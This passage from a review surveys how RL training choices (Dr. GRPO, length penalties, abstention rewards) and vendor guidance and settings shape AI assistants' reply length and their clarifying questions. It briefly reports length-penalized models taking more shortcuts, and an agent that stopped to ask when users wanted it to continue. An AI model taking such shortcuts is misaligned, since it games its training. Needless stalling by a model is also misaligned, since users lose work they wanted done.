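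Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition math using both versions. At first, answers grew longer with both versions as scores improved. When the improvement slowed, answers kept growing with ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On five math tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate. So the division accounts for some of the growth in length, but not all, since answers also grew without it.

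The problem also occurs with PPO. Its formula has no such division, but all five open-source implementations the researchers checked included one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds separate evidence that wrong answers drive the growth in length. With a simpler training method, models trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than models trained only on right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when replies get longer without getting more accurate.

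The link to incomplete questions is indirect. If no answer to a question can be right, every answer earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. The length term affects training on hard questions that the model sometimes gets right. On those questions, the model can learn that longer wrong answers are penalized less, and it may then also write longer answers when no answer is possible. Liu and colleagues didn't test incomplete questions, so this is an inference.

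The choice of training questions probably matters more than whether GRPO divides by length. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) points out that RLVR normally uses only fully specified questions, so a model gets no training in stopping when information is missing. Gu and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems and rewarded abstaining. Their version of GRPO still divided by length, but replies to incomplete questions fell from 2,606 tokens to 1,765 for the distilled model and from 2,839 to 1,200 for Qwen3.

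### Length penalties for reasoning

A developer can also penalize long reasoning directly. A common version rewards a right answer with 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer with 0. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simple penalties like this often lower accuracy, partly because they aren't adjusted for the difficulty of the problem.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding only short correct answers with rewarding all short answers. Accuracy was higher and replies were shorter when only correct answers qualified. If wrong answers also qualify, a short wrong answer can earn about as much as a long correct one, which weakens the incentive to answer correctly.

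A length penalty can discourage good reasoning even if it applies only to right answers. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for the shorter half of the right answers, 0.5 for the longer half and 0 for wrong answers. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and gets 12 right. Six earn 1, six earn 0.5 and four earn 0, for an average of about 0.56. The longer right answers score below this average, so training makes them less likely, even when their reasoning is sound.

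If the model gets only 8 right, the average reward is 6/16, or 0.375, and the longer right answers score above it. With these rewards, the problem appears once more than two-thirds of the answers are right. The Metis developers solved this by setting any negative advantage for a right answer to zero. Short right answers are then still reinforced, and long ones are no longer penalized.

Such penalties do nothing about an incomplete question unless the training counts abstention as a right answer, because otherwise no reply to it qualifies.

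Shorter reasoning can have other side effects. The LessWrong post *side effects of length penalty in rl* describes training two small models on math with GRPO and a length penalty. The models took more shortcuts, but in a separate test with hints, they were also more likely to mention in their reasoning that they had used the hint, even among texts of the same length. It is unclear why.

### Penalizing only the text after the gap

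A penalty can instead target the reasoning that follows the discovery of a gap. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\mathrm{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where acc is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Another language model finds that sentence. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, it earns 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12, it earns about 0.92.

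A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but in the experiment the models mostly shortened the reasoning instead. The researchers trained the four small models with this reward, with a reward for accuracy alone, and with accuracy minus a plain length penalty:

| Training reward | Tokens, unanswerable | Tokens, answerable | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
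| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Accuracy and plain length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| Accuracy and penalty after the gap | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models abstain more often, so that improvement didn't depend on a length penalty. The plain penalty cut reasoning by about three-quarters on every kind of question and lowered accuracy the most. The targeted penalty lowered accuracy less, but it also left more than twice as much text. A milder plain penalty that left as much text might also have lowered accuracy less.

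Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model start by judging whether the question is answerable. If it judges that the question isn't, it has to stop reasoning and abstain. A small length reward applies only to failures. It slightly favors shorter replies when the model answers an incomplete question and longer replies when it gets a complete question wrong. Rewarding longer replies encourages the model to reason longer about problems it can't yet solve.

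| Measure | Distilled 14B, before → after | Qwen3-30B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed missing information | 45.3% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 72.9% |
| Abstained on incomplete questions | 18.6% → 88.5% | 21.1% → 72.4% |
| Tokens, incomplete questions | 2,606 → 349 | 2,839 → 343 |
| Right on complete questions | 91.8% → 86.8% | 97.5% → 93.4% |
| Tokens, complete questions | 1,687 → 845 | 2,659 → 810 |

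The trained models abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed a gap, a result the paper emphasizes, but this is largely because the required format links noticing a gap to abstaining. The abstention rates themselves are more informative. For Qwen3, an instruction to check for missing information first raised abstention to 65.8% without training, so the method added less than 7 percentage points, and the trained model still missed more than a quarter of the gaps.

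Accuracy on complete questions fell by 4 to 5 points, but shorter reasoning may not be the cause. The trained models declined to answer 7.6% and 5.3% of these questions. If the accuracy figures count those as wrong, the models were right on about 94% and 99% of the questions they answered, slightly better than before training. They may have declined mainly the harder questions.

Long reasoning is most likely to be useful on hard, complete problems. Gu and colleagues tested 450 olympiad-level problems, but only on the models they had trained on incomplete questions without Judge-Then-Solve. After training, Qwen3's replies shrank from about 44,000 tokens to 34,800, and the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9%, or two more problems. About a fifth of its original reasoning was therefore unnecessary even on these problems. Its replies were still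 more than 40 times as long as those the Judge-Then-Solve version gave to ordinary complete questions.

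## Instructions and settings in deployed assistants

Besides training an assistant, a company can influence when it asks questions and how much it writes by giving it written guidance and by offering settings that developers and users can adjust.

OpenAI's main guidance is the Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a framework for how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI introduced it in May 2024, the default behaviors already included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". The Spec isn't evidence of what the models do. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

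### When to ask, under the 2025 version

In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) weighs the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for the missing detail in the conversation, in files or on the web, and ask only if the detail is still unclear. It should usually attempt the request and mention what would improve the answer, unless the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious or the task is too ambiguous. Instead of asking a trivial question, the model can state an assumption for the user to correct.

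Several examples show how this is supposed to work:

| Request | Intended reply |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | List those in Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which of three teams the user means, unless stored information about the user makes it clear |
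| A developer's instruction to translate Python code and output only JavaScript | Translate it, with the assumed runtime environment in a code comment |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication |

The Rochester reply is a provisional guess. A wrong guess about the Giants would probably be worse for the reader, because it would produce a long list of the wrong players. In the developer's case, replying with a question could break the program that is meant to receive JavaScript.

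The advice to attempt an answer first works best when a wrong guess is easy to correct, which it often wasn't in sharded conversations.

OpenAI also ranks five outcomes when a model is uncertain. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Ordinary RLVR gives the last three a reward of zero, so it doesn't teach this ranking.

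The ranking alone also doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 10, 9, 5, 3 and 0 points, and the model's best guess is right with probability *p*. The expected scores are

$$\text{confident: } 10p \qquad \text{hedged: } 9p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 6p \qquad \text{no answer: } 5$$

With these points, hedging is best when *p* is between one third and three quarters. With 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, which give the same ranking, hedging is never better than both alternatives, and the model should answer confidently when *p* is above one half and not answer when it is below. A developer who wants provisional guesses therefore has to decide how much worse a confident mistake is than a hedged one.

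### Competing rules about length

The 2025 version gives reasons for both long and short replies. OpenAI wants replies to be thorough, detailed and educational, and prefers a finished piece of work, such as a whole email, to one the user has to complete. But it also wants the model to avoid redundant text, because it wastes the user's time and the developer's money. The model shouldn't repeat what it has already explained, apologize more than once or add generic disclaimers.

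These rules can conflict. In the bedroom example, advice on rollers and drying times could count as educational or as unnecessary. The preference for finished work favors writing the Valentine's card at once, but the example favors asking a question first, because a generic card wouldn't help much. Examples can settle individual cases, but a user may ask for something that none of them resembles.

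Under the guidance for voice conversations, the model should typically answer a clear question without adding one of its own. But the answer should be as complex as the question requires, so an explanation of the causes of the First World War may run to several paragraphs.

### What changed in October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and retired most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganized the Spec because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

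*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec for German readers. Under this version, a model should still disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

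Another rule, relevant to conversations that go wrong after a guess, is that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Llama 3.1 8B didn't do this in the pastry conversation and kept its invented croissant in the calorie calculation. Cornelißen adds that an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority, and that a one-time request shouldn't become a permanent preference. For example, a user who once wanted a detailed answer shouldn't get long answers to everything.

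*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and concludes that they are similar overall in philosophy and practice. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings if it can and ask for clarification as needed. Covering every meaning avoids a premature answer but may produce an overlong one.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The bank details example has an obvious answer, since almost anyone would check before sending money to a new account. It would be harder to decide whether an agent should ask about a 5% increase in a regular bill.

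On length, Cornelißen reports that style should now depend more on the user's preferences. This avoids conflicting rules, but the model must judge how much text a user wants. Preference training shapes that judgment, and both reward models and human voters have tended to favor longer replies, so whether the change makes replies shorter has to be measured.

### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

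In January 2026, Anthropic published its current constitution, which describes the character and behavior it wants from its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two companies' guidance on asking questions is much the same. Under the constitution, Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous.

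The constitution also covers long tasks that Claude does on its own. Stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for a way to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. The best time to stop and wait is just before a potentially destructive action.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, which have favored answering first. In the November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic told the model to do its best to answer an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 called for concise replies to very simple questions and thorough replies to complex ones.

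Changing a prompt is easier than changing a model, but it may have little effect. Telling GPT-4o that it could ask for clarification barely helped in sharded conversations, and both companies' agents seldom asked questions in *PersonaCUABench*.

### Verbosity, token limits and reasoning effort

OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting with GPT-5 in August 2025 for developers using its API. The setting influences how long the model's visible reply is, and it can be low, medium or high, with medium as the default at launch. Developers can still ask for more or less detail in the prompt.

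A token limit cuts a reply off whether or not the answer is complete. To reduce this problem, the 2025 Spec provides for telling the model about any limit the developer has set. In OpenAI's example, a user wants every variable renamed in a file that is too long for a limit of 1,024 tokens. The model should explain the limit, output the first part of the file and offer to continue. It shouldn't refuse or replace parts of the file with an outline.

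The reasoning effort setting affects how much a model reasons before it replies. Its default was also medium when GPT-5 launched. The API's output limit applies to both reasoning and visible text, so if the limit is 1,000 tokens and the model uses 800 for reasoning, only 200 remain for the answer. Anthropic's effort setting, introduced with Claude Opus 4.5, is a single control that affects reasoning, visible text and tool use.

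None of these settings supplies a missing detail. In the bedroom example, low verbosity might remove the advice on rollers but leave the 9.4 litres. It could even make the reply worse by removing the sentence that states which walls the model assumed. More reasoning might help the model detect that a detail is missing, but can't provide it.

Defaults can also change without any action by the user. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company reduced the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 in January 2026 because users preferred faster replies. It also reduced the extended setting by mistake and restored it on February 4.

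A new model can respond differently to the same instructions. In a guide for developers who are changing models, Microsoft says that GPT-5.0 follows instructions literally and avoids filling in missing information, while GPT-5.1 and later models fill gaps, infer missing steps and adjust their verbosity to the context. Filling gaps could help someone who wrote a careless prompt, but it also creates more opportunities for a wrong guess. Microsoft's description is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often the models guess correctly.

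### Questions before long tasks

The value of a question depends heavily on how much work a wrong guess would waste. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of asking. If the user's reply settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$pC > q \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{q}{C}$$

Suppose a wrong guess about Rochester wastes 20 seconds of the user's time and a question takes 10. Asking is worthwhile only if the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. If an agent's wrong guess would waste two hours of work, a one-minute question is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%.

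But if the user has left and a reply would take three hours, waiting would take longer than repeating the two hours of work, so the agent should continue with whatever doesn't depend on the missing detail. This is a good reason to ask before a long task begins, while the user is still there.

If a mistake is irreversible, *C* may be far larger than the time lost, so asking a question first is worthwhile even if the assistant is nearly certain that it has understood. The February version of OpenAI's Spec (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

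Several products ask questions at the start of a task. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's deep research feature in February 2025 for reports that can take many minutes, and designed it to ask about missing details first. Another model then consolidated the user's request and replies into a fuller instruction before the research began. OpenAI left both steps out of the API version it released later that year, so developers had to add them or send a complete instruction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model can ask multiple-choice questions during a task, and a planning mode lets the user review a plan before the agent changes any files.

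OpenAI writes in its notes that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in ChatGPT in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it is still working. The company expects this to reduce the need for further turns, but the notes give no figures. Showing the plan helps only if the plan includes the mistaken assumption and the user notices it. In *Is That Clear?*, people who had answered questions read the resulting answers less carefully.

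Developers can also let users undo a model's wrong guesses, and tell the model that they can. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 describes how the makers of Cursor, a code editor, found that the model sometimes stopped to ask for direction when users would have preferred it to continue. They explained in the prompt that users could undo or reject its changes, so it could act first and let the user decide afterwards. They also found its messages too wordy and its code too terse, so they set verbosity to low and asked in the prompt for more readable, detailed code.

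Limits on what an agent may do provide another safeguard. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle to the Spec that compares an agent to a consultant who acts only within an agreed scope of actions and costs. Under another principle, on side effects, agents should favor actions that the user can reverse. In October 2026 OpenAI moved this second principle from the highest level of authority to the user level, where, as Mowshowitz notes, a user can explicitly override it.

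### Changes that OpenAI reports

OpenAI has repeatedly adjusted the length and style of ChatGPT's replies. The changes below come from OpenAI's release notes, the last two as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Date | Model | Stated change |
|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Puts the most important information first more reliably |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
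| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "If you want…" |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long replies and fewer bullet points |
| October 29, 2026 | GPT-6 in Chat | More concise replies for some users |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens |

These notes show that OpenAI considered wordiness worth correcting. They don't include reply lengths before and after the changes, so they don't show how much the replies improved. A fixed set of prompts with minimal sufficient answers, like the one Borisov and colleagues wrote, could be used to measure the improvement.

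The teasers that OpenAI reduced in March come after an answer and offer more text, whereas a clarifying question gets a detail that the answer needs. A developer who measured only how many replies end with a question or an offer could mistake a drop in teasers for a drop in useful questions, or the reverse.

The October update to GPT-6 came out on the same day as the new Model Spec, but it applied only to signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. On Plus and Pro, it changed only the model that takes over when users reach their message limit. For GPT-6.2, output tokens are an ambiguous measure of reply length because OpenAI's API includes reasoning in the count, so the visible replies may have stayed the same length.

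In June 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its reasoning model o4-mini after less than a week. The company had intended the update to improve the length of replies, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI's notes don't explain what caused the increase or whether replies had become longer or shorter. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking other behaviors after a length correction, which would apply to an update like this one.
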